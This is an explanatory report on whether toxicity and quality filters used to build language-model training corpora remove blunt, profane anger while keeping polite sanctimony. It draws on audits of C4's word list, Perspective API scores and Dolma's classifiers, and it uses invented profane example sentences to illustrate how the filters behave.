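# Do toxicity and quality filters remove blunt anger and keep polite sanctimony?

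## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Data filtering is how developers choose which documents a language model learns from. The model learns by predicting text, first from a huge corpus (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of more carefully chosen text that turns it into an assistant (post-training). Most of the pretraining corpus comes from the open web, which contains a lot of spam, pornography, abuse and broken text, so developers discard most of what they collect before training begins. Toxicity filters are meant to remove abusive text, and quality filters are meant to remove badly written or useless text.

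The claim is that toxicity and quality filters, as a side effect, remove blunt anger from training data and keep polite sanctimony. For example, they might drop a post in which a tenant swears at a cheating landlord, because it looks abusive, but keep one in which a tenant calmly describes their own high principles. A model trained on the remaining text would learn from a lopsided sample of how people talk about right and wrong, and it might end up sounding more sanctimonious. The two posts differ in moral register, which means how someone expresses a moral judgment, as distinct from its content.

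### How a web corpus is made

The raw material is usually Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI filtered this archive for one of its open models. The developers took 104 snapshots of the archive and extracted the readable text from each page, which gave 252.6 billion documents. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites. Simple rules then removed pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, repeated themselves, or contained stock spam phrases. A small classifier identified the language of each page, and the developers kept only English. These steps, with some further rules about individual sentences, removed 84.6% of the documents.

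Deduplication then removed exact copies, near copies and repeated passages, which cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Last, a quality classifier scored each remaining page by its resemblance to a set of approved examples, and the developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers so they could draw more heavily on the better pages.

The steps for web pages in *Olmo 3* include no toxicity classifier, though many other pipelines have one. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), gives the usual order as quality filtering, deduplication, then toxicity filtering. *Toxicity of the Commons*, by Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), sorts most toxicity filters into three types: blocklists of web addresses, lists of banned words, and trained classifiers that score the text.

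It is hard to know how many models were trained on text that went through such a filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, searched 55 technical reports for accounts of how developers removed harmful text. Their table lists four models with a toxicity classifier and ten whose reports mention no harm filter, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Developers may have used filters they didn't report, so outsiders can test the claim properly only on open pipelines and have to guess about several of the assistants that people use.

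### What "toxic" means

The usual definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for moderators. *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service separately scores insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. Wang and colleagues note that researchers who filter training data have adopted the same definition of toxicity.

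This definition concerns how a comment affects other people in a conversation, regardless of whether the commenter has a just grievance. As written, it doesn't exempt polite comments, since a smooth, superior remark can be disrespectful and drive people away. Whether polite sanctimony gets through therefore depends on what classifiers have learned to treat as disrespect.

Some developers mean something else by "toxicity". *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, describes a filter that drops the 5% of web documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Its classifiers were trained mainly on labels from Arnett and colleagues, which cover bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion and ability, plus violence and abuse. The people who rated the sample texts for that project deliberately disregarded slurs and offensive terms, because they wanted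 to catch bias rather than vocabulary. A post in which a worker curses an employer, without threatening anyone or attacking a group, fits none of these categories. The classifier may still flag it, since swearing and bigotry often appear together. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers kept the same filters for their newer model.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit in which a word list and a toxicity classifier often disagreed about the same sentences. The choice of filter therefore matters a good deal, and a result for one filter is weak evidence about another.

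### Wording and stance

"Blunt anger" and "polite sanctimony" each combine a kind of wording with a moral stance. The wording can be profane or civil. The speaker can complain about a wrong or use it to look better than other people. Either wording can go with either stance, and the invented sentences below express the same grievance, an employer withholding wages, in all four combinations.

| | Complaint about a wrong | Elevation of the speaker |
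|---|---|---|
| Profane wording | Blunt anger: "The bastards kept three weeks of our wages. Pay us our fucking money." | Hostile sanctimony: "The bastards kept three weeks of our wages, and I'm the only one with the guts to say so, you fucking cowards." |
| Civil wording | Civil complaint: "The company has kept three weeks of our wages. That is wrong, and it should pay us now." | Polite sanctimony: "The company has kept three weeks of our wages. I have always held myself to a higher standard of fairness, and it saddens me that so few others do." |

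The claim compares opposite corners of this table, which differ in both wording and stance, so it is easy to misinterpret. A filter that drops blunt anger and keeps polite sanctimony might keep civil complaint at exactly the same rate. Such a filter would favour politeness rather than sanctimony. The remaining text would be calmer, and civil complaint would increase relative to anger as much as sanctimony would. To show that a filter favours sanctimony itself, a researcher has to hold the wording fixed and vary only the stance.

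In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) separated tone from content in this way. They used 2,030 memes from a standard hate-speech dataset that had a single label for "hateful". Three annotators each judged every meme for incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) and for intolerance (content that attacks groups or pluralism). Half the memes were neither, 31% were both, 13% were only uncivil, and 6% were only intolerant. The two expert annotators agreed well on both judgments. Intolerance is different from self-elevation, so these percentages don't measure how common sanctimony is. But the study shows that people can label tone and content separately, and that a fair number of memes have one problem without the other, which a single label doesn't record.

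### Grandstanding, and why motive is out of reach

The nearest philosophical concept to sanctimony is moral grandstanding, which Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke define as the use of moral talk for self-promotion. On their account, grandstanders speak in public to impress others with their moral qualities.

Much moral grandstanding is loud. In *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019) mention joining in public shaming, trumping up charges, exaggerating outrage and making ever stronger claims to outdo the previous speaker. They distinguish two routes to status, prestige (winning admiration) and dominance (shaming or subduing rivals). Across their studies, people with stronger grandstanding motives reported more moral and political conflict in their lives. Polite sanctimony mostly seeks prestige. Grandstanding that seeks dominance reads much more like the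 "fucking cowards" sentence, and a toxicity filter may well remove a lot of it. Filtering could therefore reduce the total amount of grandstanding in a corpus while leaving its politest form untouched.

A second difficulty is that grandstanding depends on motive, which can't be read directly from text. Grubbs and colleagues compare it with lying, since two people can say the same false sentence when only one means to deceive. They measured it by asking people about their own motives, which nobody can do for the writers of billions of web pages. Flowerree and Satta, in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse*, go further and argue that nothing in the content or presentation of a remark identifies it as grandstanding. They add that wanting others to recognise one's goodwill is a normal part of belonging to a moral community, and is easy to mistake for vanity. Tosi and Warmke are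 more hopeful, because a speaker's character, history of moral talk and tone of voice often help to identify grandstanding. A web page reduced to plain text has lost nearly all of that context. The polite sanctimony in the table could come from a vain colleague, or from a scrupulous payroll manager who is sincerely upset.

For that reason "polite sanctimony" here describes how a text presents its speaker, whatever the speaker privately wanted.

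### Two measurable stand-ins

No large collection of text is labelled for "polite sanctimony", so evidence has to come from related concepts. One is moralization, the use of moral values to justify a demand or position. The best resource for it is *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), which contains 11,503 German passages from seven genres, including parliamentary debates, letters to the editor, court reports and Wikipedia discussions.

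They began with a dictionary of about 3,000 words that tend to signal morality and pulled out passages containing at least one of them. Containing such a word doesn't by itself make a passage moralizing. In one of their contrasting pairs, a passage counts as moralizing because it attacks a mayor for ignoring child poverty while spending on prestige projects and says that politicians should answer for it. The other passage doesn't count because it only reports that researchers collected data on child poverty. Two annotators with linguistic training sorted each passage by whether it tied a value to a demand or only mentioned the subject. Their agreement reached 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neutral mentions outnumbered moralizations in every genre, so a simple count of moral words would badly overstate how much moralizing a corpus contains.

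Annotators with different experience agreed less. On a test set of 150 passages, student assistants labeled 23–24% as containing moralizing, the project's experts 38% on average, and language models 59%. A researcher who uses a language model to count the moralizing in a training corpus should expect a much higher count than experts would give.

More seriously, moralization doesn't separate sanctimony from complaint. The civil complaint, "That is wrong, and it should pay us now," moralizes because it appeals to a value and makes a demand, but the speaker isn't claiming to be better than anyone. Condescension, the other stand-in, is closer to sanctimony in one respect, because a condescending writer talks down to someone. But people can also be condescending about subjects that aren't moral, such as spreadsheets. Each measure catches part of polite sanctimony along with a lot of other text,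 so evidence about either one, including the condescension data presented later, is only indirect evidence about the claim.

### The argument in four links

The full claim is a chain:

1. Filters treat the registers differently, removing a larger share of blunt anger than of polite sanctimony.
2. That difference changes the finished corpus, after all the other steps and sources have had their effect.
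3. A model trained on the corpus learns the changed balance and reproduces it when it talks about right and wrong.
4. The change survives post-training, which reshapes the model's manner on purpose.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. A toxicity filter might be heavily biased and still make little difference, for example because deduplication or the choice of sources has a much larger effect. Or the corpus might shift a great deal and post-training might then undo the shift. No known study follows both registers from raw web pages to a finished assistant, so this report has to build its case from studies of single links.

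The first two links do come with some exact arithmetic. Call the share of a given kind of text that survives filtering its retention rate. Let A be the amount of blunt anger before filtering and S the amount of polite sanctimony, with retention rates a and s. Afterwards the corpus holds a × A of anger and s × S of sanctimony, and so

(s × S) / (a × A) = (S / A) × (s / a)

Filtering multiplies the ratio of sanctimony to anger by s / a, the retention ratio. When the retention ratio is above 1, the filter keeps a larger share of the sanctimony than of the anger.

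Suppose blunt anger and polite sanctimony each make up 2% of a corpus of one billion words. Filtering keeps 40% of the anger, 90% of the sanctimony and 90% of all text.

| | Words before | Words after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt anger | 20 million | 8 million | 2% | 0.9% |
| Polite sanctimony | 20 million | 18 million | 2% | 2% |
| All text | 1,000 million | 900 million | 100% | 100% |

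The retention ratio is 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, so the ratio of sanctimony to anger rises from 1 to 2.25. It rises because anger's share of the corpus falls while sanctimony's share stays the same.

"More sanctimonious" can mean that when the model moralizes, it uses the polite, superior register more often than the angry one. The ratio of sanctimony to anger in the filtered text bears on that. It can also mean that the model is sanctimonious more often overall. The relevant measure is then sanctimony's share of all the filtered text, which rises only if sanctimony survives filtering at a higher rate than text in general.

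This limits how much a light filter can raise any kind of text's share of the documents. If a filter removes 5% of documents, as the one in *Apertus* does for each language, a kind of text that survives completely increases its share by only about a twentieth, from 2% to 2.1%. The ratio of sanctimony to anger has no such limit, since the filter could in principle remove nearly all the anger. Quality filters that remove most of the text can change the share far more. If one kept 10% of all text but 20% of the polite sanctimony, sanctimony's share would double.

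## Word lists that drop a page for a single word

The simplest toxicity filter is a list of banned words, and the best-documented case is C4, a web corpus that Google researchers built in 2019 to train a model called T5. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe the cleaning rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a punctuation mark. They dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained any word on a public list of "bad words".

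Some of the researchers' other rules were milder. For example, they removed only the lines that contained "Javascript", but they removed a whole page if it contained one banned word, regardless of what the word meant in context or what else was on the page. They did this because they thought offensive language was unlikely to help with the tasks they had in mind, such as translation and summarization.

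### A list made for image searches

Google's researchers took the list from Shutterstock, a company that licenses images. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) began as a filter for the company's autocomplete and recommendations. The staff chose words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and they admit that the answers are subjective. Leaving a word out of autocomplete does little harm, since someone who wants a picture of a nude can still type the word. In C4, the same entry removes every page containing the word, including pages of art history.

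*swearWords.json*, an undated list of 341 entries on GitHub, appears to be an early copy of Shutterstock's list, since it contains every entry that published studies quote from that list. Most entries are pornographic search terms or words for body parts and sexual acts. It also includes some everyday swearing, such as "fuck", "shit", "asshole", "bitch", "bollocks", "piece of shit" and "sucks", but not "damn", "hell", "crap" or "idiot". Someone could call a landlord a thieving idiot who belongs in hell without matching any entry.

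But the entries include "rape", "incest", "swastika" and "pornography", which appear in sober writing about serious wrongs and in a good deal of sanctimonious writing. The filter would drop a page on which a columnist politely laments other people's taste for pornography.

Stranisci and Hardmeier took samples from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl and ran Shutterstock's list over sentences that mention a known person. The five most common matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Some of the matches for "dick" may simply be men called Dick, since these sentences all name people. None of the five is mainly a word for telling someone off, which suggests that angry speech makes up a small part of what the list removes. The list could still remove a large part of the angry speech.

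### The four sentences

The four sentences about withheld wages show how much the result depends on small details of the filter. Each is too short for C4's five-sentence minimum, so the table assumes that each one opens a longer page with no other banned words. Such filters usually ignore capitalization and match whole words, because otherwise "ass" would delete every page containing "class". Under whole-word matching, "fuck" doesn't catch "fucking", and "fucking" isn't in *swearWords.json*. The version Google used may have been longer, so the table shows both possibilities.

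| | Strongest words | List has only "fuck" | List also has "fucking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt anger | bastards, fucking | Kept | Dropped |
| Hostile sanctimony | bastards, fucking, cowards | Kept | Dropped |
| Civil complaint | none | Kept | Kept |
| Polite sanctimony | none | Kept | Kept |

The speaker's stance makes no difference in either case. When the list works as intended, it drops both the self-righteous "fucking cowards" sentence and the plain angry one, and keeps both the civil complaint and the polite sanctimony. A word list can therefore favour polite sanctimony over blunt anger, but on single sentences like these it does so only because it favours clean language.

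### Why long pages suffer most

Because one match is enough, a page's chance of survival falls with its length. Suppose each word on a page has the same small probability p of being on the list, independently of the others. The first word is safe with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p)², and a page of n words survives with probability

(1 − p)^n

If one word in 2,000 is on the list, the results are as follows.

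| Length of page | Expected banned words | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 0.1 | 90% |
| 500 words | 0.25 | 78% |
| 2,000 words | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 words | 5 | 0.7% |

An essay whose author never uses a listed word has p = 0 and survives at any length.

In forum threads of ten 200-word comments with the same rate of swearing, about 90% of comments contain no banned word. But a clean comment stays in the corpus only if the other nine are also clean, which has about a 41% chance (the unrounded share of clean comments raised to the ninth power). The filter therefore removes about 59% of the clean comments along with all the profane ones. For example, it removes a tenant's polite description of a broken boiler if a neighbour calls the landlord an asshole in the same thread.

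Real swearing comes in bursts, which weakens the effect of length. If banned words always arrived five at a time, at the same overall rate, a 2,000-word thread would pass the filter about 82% of the time instead of 37%. Longer pages would still be removed more often, and the figures for C4 fit this pattern. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with a version made without the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but those pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), or about 21%. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430. Length may not fully explain this, since the removed pages could also belong to genres that run long, such as erotic fiction.

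The length effect complicates the retention ratio of sanctimony to anger, because the filter keeps or drops each thread whole and so can't change the ratio within it. Sanctimony gains only where it appears on different pages from the swearing, such as opinion columns, personal essays or company statements about values. If civil complaint appears mostly in mixed threads and polite sanctimony mostly in essays, the rule would also favour sanctimony over civil complaint, even though both are equally clean. This bias would come from where people write rather than what they say. No study has measured where the two kinds of writing appear, so this is a guess.

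### The audit of C4

Outsiders rarely see what a filter removed. Dodge and colleagues recovered the removed pages by running the pipeline on the same snapshot with and without the word list. The list had removed any page that appeared only in the version made without it.

To find out what these pages were about, they used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by characteristic vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the removed pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law and politics, religion, gaming or infant care, and some consisted of hate speech.

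They then used 22 search patterns for words about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion to calculate how strongly each kind of mention was associated with removal. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the strongest association, ahead of racial and ethnic terms. This analysis ranks the identities but doesn't give a removal rate for each. The researchers also read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of those were about same-sex marriage or dating.

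The dialect results are the most striking. An existing statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data, estimated which variety of English each page most resembled. Removal rates differed widely:

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

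These labels describe the text, and the researchers avoided guessing who wrote it. A model trained on tweets may also misjudge ordinary web pages. If it learned to treat some swear words as signs of a dialect, part of the gap is circular, because the same words would determine both the label and the removal.

Only 0.07% of the pages in the finished C4 corpus counted as African American English. Given the 42% removal rate, the share before the word list was applied was only about 0.1%. The list treated this kind of text very unequally, but most of the text's scarcity in C4 must come from earlier steps or from the makeup of the web crawl itself. The amount of blunt anger in the corpus could likewise depend mostly on how much there was before any word list was applied.

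The audit gives useful but indirect evidence for the claim about anger. It shows that a single word can remove a page on a harmless subject, and that such a rule can remove a much larger share of one kind of writing than of another. Dodge and colleagues didn't label pages for anger, complaint or moralizing, so their work gives no retention rate for blunt anger or polite sanctimony. The dialect figures can't substitute for those rates, because African American English isn't a register of anger, and a page in that dialect may be a recipe or a love letter. The researchers do note that people can express hateful or lewd ideas without any telltale words, while impoliteness sometimes serves friendly or constructive purposes. They recommend against using word lists to filter web corpora at all.

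### Who still uses word lists

Some developers have kept the rule. *Fietje* (2024), the report on a Dutch language model, includes a list of words that each disqualified a whole document from the training data. The list is closer to the vocabulary of ordinary anger than Shutterstock's is. It has "idioot" (idiot), "verdomme" (damn it) and "klootzak" (roughly, bastard), as well as "shit" and "fuck". The Dutch for "the landlord is an idiot" would therefore disqualify a page, whereas the English sentence matches nothing in *swearWords.json*. The developers knew the list was strict, and they mention "zak", which can be an insult but also means a bag. They accepted the losses because they were further training an existing model and wanted high-quality text. They planned to add other measures later, such as an automatic classifier.

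A word list can also be used less drastically. Arnett and colleagues describe how the makers of ROOTS, a 2022 multilingual corpus, removed texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam. Under a proportional rule, one curse in a 2,000-word thread hardly matters, so long texts are largely not penalized for their length. Context remains a problem for any list. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found many uses of "bitch", all referring to dogs or other animals.

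Developers of several prominent recent corpora have blocked web addresses instead. According to Arnett and colleagues, the makers of FineWeb, a large public corpus from 2024, and of the training data for Meta's Llama 3 removed pages from sites on banned lists. The developers of Olmo 3 also removed spam and adult sites by address in 2025. Word lists may still be in use elsewhere, because Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports tend to describe filtering in very general terms. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, mentions "heuristics" and classifiers for harmful content without enough detail for anyone to reproduce them. Arnett and colleagues also name Gopher and Chinchilla among the later models trained on C4, so one team's choice of list in 2019 affected models that other teams built.

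An address filter blocks whole sites regardless of wording, so furious and self-congratulatory comments on the same forum are kept or removed together. Any bias between blunt anger and polite sanctimony has to come from which sites the developers block. If 5% of all blunt anger and 1% of all polite sanctimony appeared on blocked sites, the retention ratio would be 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which is close to neutral. Blocking pornography and spam probably has an effect of about that size or smaller, since neither kind of site hosts much moral argument. A list that also covered rowdy political forums could have a much larger effect.

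Arnett and colleagues warn that blocking pornographic content also reduces the amount of text in African American English and about LGBTQ+ people. One of the two studies they cite is the C4 audit, which tested a word list rather than a list of addresses, so its removal rates don't carry over to FineWeb or Olmo 3. Arnett and colleagues add that address lists do nothing directly about other offensive language. To remove abuse from otherwise acceptable sites, a developer has to examine the text itself. The usual tool for this is a toxicity classifier, which also relies heavily on profanity.

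## How toxicity classifiers score swearing and anger

A toxicity classifier is a model trained to predict how toxic readers would find a text. It has no fixed list of banned words, so in principle it can allow friendly swearing and flag an insult that contains no profanity, such as "thieving idiot", which the word list behind C4 misses. In practice, profanity still raises the scores a great deal, partly because of how developers build these classifiers.

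### From rated comments to a score

Developers first collect comments. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective API, used discussions between Wikipedia editors, among other sources. Jigsaw's *Research* page also describes a public competition based on about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform. Paid raters then read each comment without the conversation around it and mark whether it is toxic.

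Perspective publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the instructions let raters apply the label if either part was true. A rater could therefore mark a furious comment as toxic because it was rude, even if it wouldn't make anyone leave the discussion.

The developers combine the ratings into a label for each comment, and training adjusts the classifier until its outputs come close to the labels. If raters marked 90% of the training comments containing "fuck" as toxic, the word alone is a strong predictor of the label, and it will get a lot of weight unless the data include enough friendly uses for the classifier to learn the difference.

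The output is a score from 0 to 1, which is easy to misread. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, it measures neither how severe a comment is nor what share of readers would object. Jigsaw normalized the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not, and real text is mostly harmless. If a score s were exactly right for that even mix, then in a corpus where a share t of the text is toxic, the odds that a given text is toxic would be

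s / (1 − s) × t / (1 − t)

In a corpus that is 2% toxic, a text that scores 0.83 has about a 9% chance of being toxic. Deleting everything that scores above 0.8 may therefore remove mostly harmless text.

The last step is to choose that cutoff, or threshold. Published studies have used 0.5, 0.7 and 0.75, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often don't report their choice.

### Perspective's last month

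Perspective was still operating in early December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will remain active until December 31, and Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February.

Perspective API has been influential since its launch in 2017. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study it, and 29 of them used it to filter training data for language models. Developers including Google and DeepMind have reported doing this.

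Classifiers modeled on Perspective will outlast the service itself. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, describes one designed to reproduce Perspective's performance. Its developers trained it on 320,000 comments from Jigsaw's public datasets and compared its scores with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was also trained on Jigsaw's data. According to its documentation, as quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, profanity counts as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

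Jigsaw also retrained Perspective several times without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a standard set of about 100,000 text snippets that other researchers had scored by 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Most of the individual scores quoted below date from 2019 or 2020, so the current version might give lower ones.

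### From sentences to pages

These classifiers were trained on comments, which are usually much shorter than web pages. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a submission, according to Hartmann and colleagues, so a developer has to either split a page into pieces and combine their scores or leave most of the page unscored. Suppose one angry sentence on a 20-sentence page scores 0.9 and the other 19 score 0.05 each. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter keeps the page if it uses the average score (0.09) and drops it if it uses the maximum (0.9).

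*Dolma* (2024), the paper on the Allen Institute for AI's open corpus of three trillion tokens, avoided this choice by splitting web pages into sentences, scoring each one, and deleting only those above a threshold. It used two small classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments, one for "hate" and one for "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. Jigsaw's raters labelled insults and general rudeness as well as bigotry, so the "hate" model may also catch insults aimed at a landlord.

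Both classifiers use fastText, a quick method that mostly ignores word order. Roughly speaking, each word has a learned number, positive if it tends to appear in toxic comments and negative if it doesn't. The method averages these numbers across the sentence and converts the average, x, into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose every ordinary word contributes −2 and a swear word contributes +20. "Pay us our fucking money" has five words, so its average is 2.4 and its score is 0.92. In a sentence of 25 words with one swear word, the average is −1.12 and the score is 0.25. The filter would delete the short sentence and keep the long one. Real fastText models can also use short sequences of words, which this example leaves out, but longer sentences dilute the effect of a swear word in those models too. If angry people swear mostly in short bursts, this kind of filter will penalize them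 more than an essayist who uses one curse in a long sentence.

The developers tried two thresholds. At 0.4, the filter removed 5.5–7.3% of the content, and at 0.0004 it removed 29.1–34.9%. Models trained with the stricter setting generally did better on their benchmarks, but the developers chose 0.4 because they needed enough text to reach their target size. They planned to be stricter in later versions. The institute's web pipeline for Olmo 3 has no toxicity classifier, so the plan seems to have changed, at least for toxicity filtering.

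A stricter threshold can increase or reduce a filter's bias towards polite sanctimony over blunt anger. Suppose a lenient filter keeps 40% of blunt anger and 98% of polite sanctimony, so sanctimony is 2.45 times as likely to be kept. If a stricter filter keeps 30% of the anger and 60% of the sanctimony, that ratio falls to 2. If it keeps 10% of the anger and 60% of the sanctimony, the ratio rises to 6. *Dolma* reports the total amount removed but doesn't break it down by register.

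A filter that deletes single sentences has a different effect from a word list that drops whole pages. If a tenant politely describes a broken boiler and a neighbour swears in the same thread, the tenant's description stays in the corpus. If a worker lists the dates and amounts of missing wages and ends with "Pay us our fucking money", the filter deletes only the last sentence, which turns a bluntly angry post into a civil complaint. This makes the corpus calmer but doesn't favour sanctimony over other clean text.

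### Swearing that readers didn't mind

The most direct evidence about swearing comes from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). The paper surveyed 17,280 people in the United States, who rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan that Perspective had already scored. Each participant saw 20 comments, and five people rated each comment from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".

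The correlation between the ratings and Perspective's scores was only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the researchers chose more comments from the score ranges where a pilot study had found the most disagreement, and a fifth of the sample scored between 0.7 and 0.8. A random sample of web comments could therefore give a quite different figure.

Perspective was much better at recognising harmless comments than at picking out toxic ones. The raters agreed with it on 98% of the comments it scored below 0.1, but on only 51% of those it scored above 0.9. They judged the rest of those high-scoring comments less than moderately toxic.

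Of the 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective overrated most, 82% contained profanity that the raters didn't find toxic. One was "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83 although every rater called it not at all toxic. Another 6% were mildly negative remarks such as "Song sucks".

Among the comments that Perspective scored as less toxic than raters did, 39% were identity attacks and 17% were political messages that raters considered toxic. One political comment, mostly in capitals, likened its target to the rest of the Republican party and called them all "#CLOWNS". Raters gave it an average of 0.75, and Perspective gave it 0.48 on the same scale.

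The 82% is a share of the worst errors, not the share of profane comments that get inflated scores. The overrated comments aren't necessarily angry, and the best-known one is a compliment, so profanity can produce a high score without any hostility. The effect of spacing also suggests that the swear word itself raises the score. "nofuckingbody" scored 0.21, while "no fucking body" scored 0.93.

### Changing the words and keeping the message

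Surveys like this one compare comments that differ in many ways at once. A cleaner test changes a few words and keeps the meaning the same. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, which scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. The two sentences can mean the same thing in African American English, and neither is angry.

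Sap and colleagues traced the problem to the ratings. In one widely used set of 24,783 tweets, collected by starting from a list of hate-speech terms, raters labelled 77% as offensive. A classifier trained on these labels wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The researchers identified dialect with the same word-based model that the C4 audit used, so a word like "ass" could again count towards both the dialect and the offence. A second check avoided this problem by using tweets from people who had reported their own race. Those by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely as those by white authors to get the "offensive" label.

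They also had new raters judge 1,351 tweets. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect, or asked to think about the author's likely race, were less likely to say that a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. Their average was 0.44, compared with 0.55 for raters without this prompting, on a scale where 0 is "no" and 1 is "yes". So some of the bias comes from showing raters text without context. Raters' beliefs also affect their judgments. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports that raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic.

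A similar experiment would bear directly on the claim about anger. Researchers could tell half the raters that the employer really had kept three weeks' wages, and see whether they still rated "Pay us our fucking money" as toxic. No known study has tested this.

A larger experiment on wording tested AutoMod, the tool that the live-streaming site Twitch uses to block chat messages automatically. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent over 107,000 messages from four research datasets to private channels, with the filters for discrimination and slurs at their highest setting. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall. In the datasets where the hate is implied, up to 94% of hateful messages passed.

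AutoMod let through most hateful messages that contained no slurs. The researchers then took 110 of these messages and replaced the neutral name of each group with a slur for it, and AutoMod blocked all 110. They also had a language model write supportive or educational sentences around sensitive phrases, and AutoMod blocked 98.5% of them at the highest setting.

This is good evidence that wording can outweigh content in a deployed filter. But a slur adds contempt of its own, so the swap slightly changed the message. Slurs also differ from ordinary swearing, for which AutoMod has a separate setting that the researchers didn't test. And AutoMod moderates live chat, where decisions have to be almost instant. Nobody has shown that developers filter training corpora with anything like it, so the 100% figure can't be used as an estimate of how much text is removed in pretraining.

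People can learn to exploit this sensitivity to wording. *RECAST* (Wright, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that highlights the words behind a toxicity score and suggests milder ones. When users edited their text to lower the score, the scores no longer reliably predicted what human raters found toxic.

Muralikumar and colleagues (2023) identify formality as another hidden influence on toxicity scores. Its effect is hard to separate from that of civility, because "Pay us our fucking money" is profane, blunt and informal, and we couldn't tell from a high score which of these mattered. If informality raises scores by itself, "you guys owe us big time" would score higher than "the company owes us a substantial sum", although neither is rude. Polite sanctimony would also get lower scores because it is usually written in fairly formal prose, as would legal notices and encyclopedia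 articles.

### Anger without swearing

Many furious people don't swear, and it is much less clear whether classifiers also flag their anger. These scores from Perspective give a rough idea.

| Text | Swearing | Hostility | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I saw him yesterday." | No | No | 0.06 | Sap and colleagues |
| "I saw his ass yesterday." | Yes | No | 0.95 | Sap and colleagues |
| "holy shit, you are perfect!" | Yes | No | 0.83 | Kumar and colleagues |
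| A complaint about both US parties that begins "I'm so sick of this mess" | Only "suck", in a hashtag | Yes | About 0.5 | Kumar and colleagues |
| The "#CLOWNS" comment | No | Yes | 0.48 | Kumar and colleagues |

A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would delete the compliment and keep both angry comments. With a threshold of 0.4, it would delete everything except "I saw him yesterday". Anger without swearing seems to score in the middle of the scale, so whether a filter keeps it depends on the threshold the developer chooses. But researchers picked these few examples to illustrate other points, and the examples come from different years. Dolma's classifiers also have their own scale, so its threshold of 0.4 doesn't correspond to a Perspective score of 0.4.

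Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's scores were a poor match for human coders' judgments of incivility. The best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. Members of Congress presumably don't swear much in public, so some of the missed cases may be hostility in clean language. But false alarms also lower F1, so the score alone doesn't establish that Perspective misses this kind of hostility.

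A proper test would write the same complaint in four versions, crossing calm with angry and clean with profane:

- **Calm and clean:** "They forgot to pay us again."
- **Calm and profane:** "Shit, they forgot to pay us again."
- **Angry and clean:** "You thieves, you forgot to pay us again."
- **Angry and profane:** "You fucking thieves, you forgot to pay us again."

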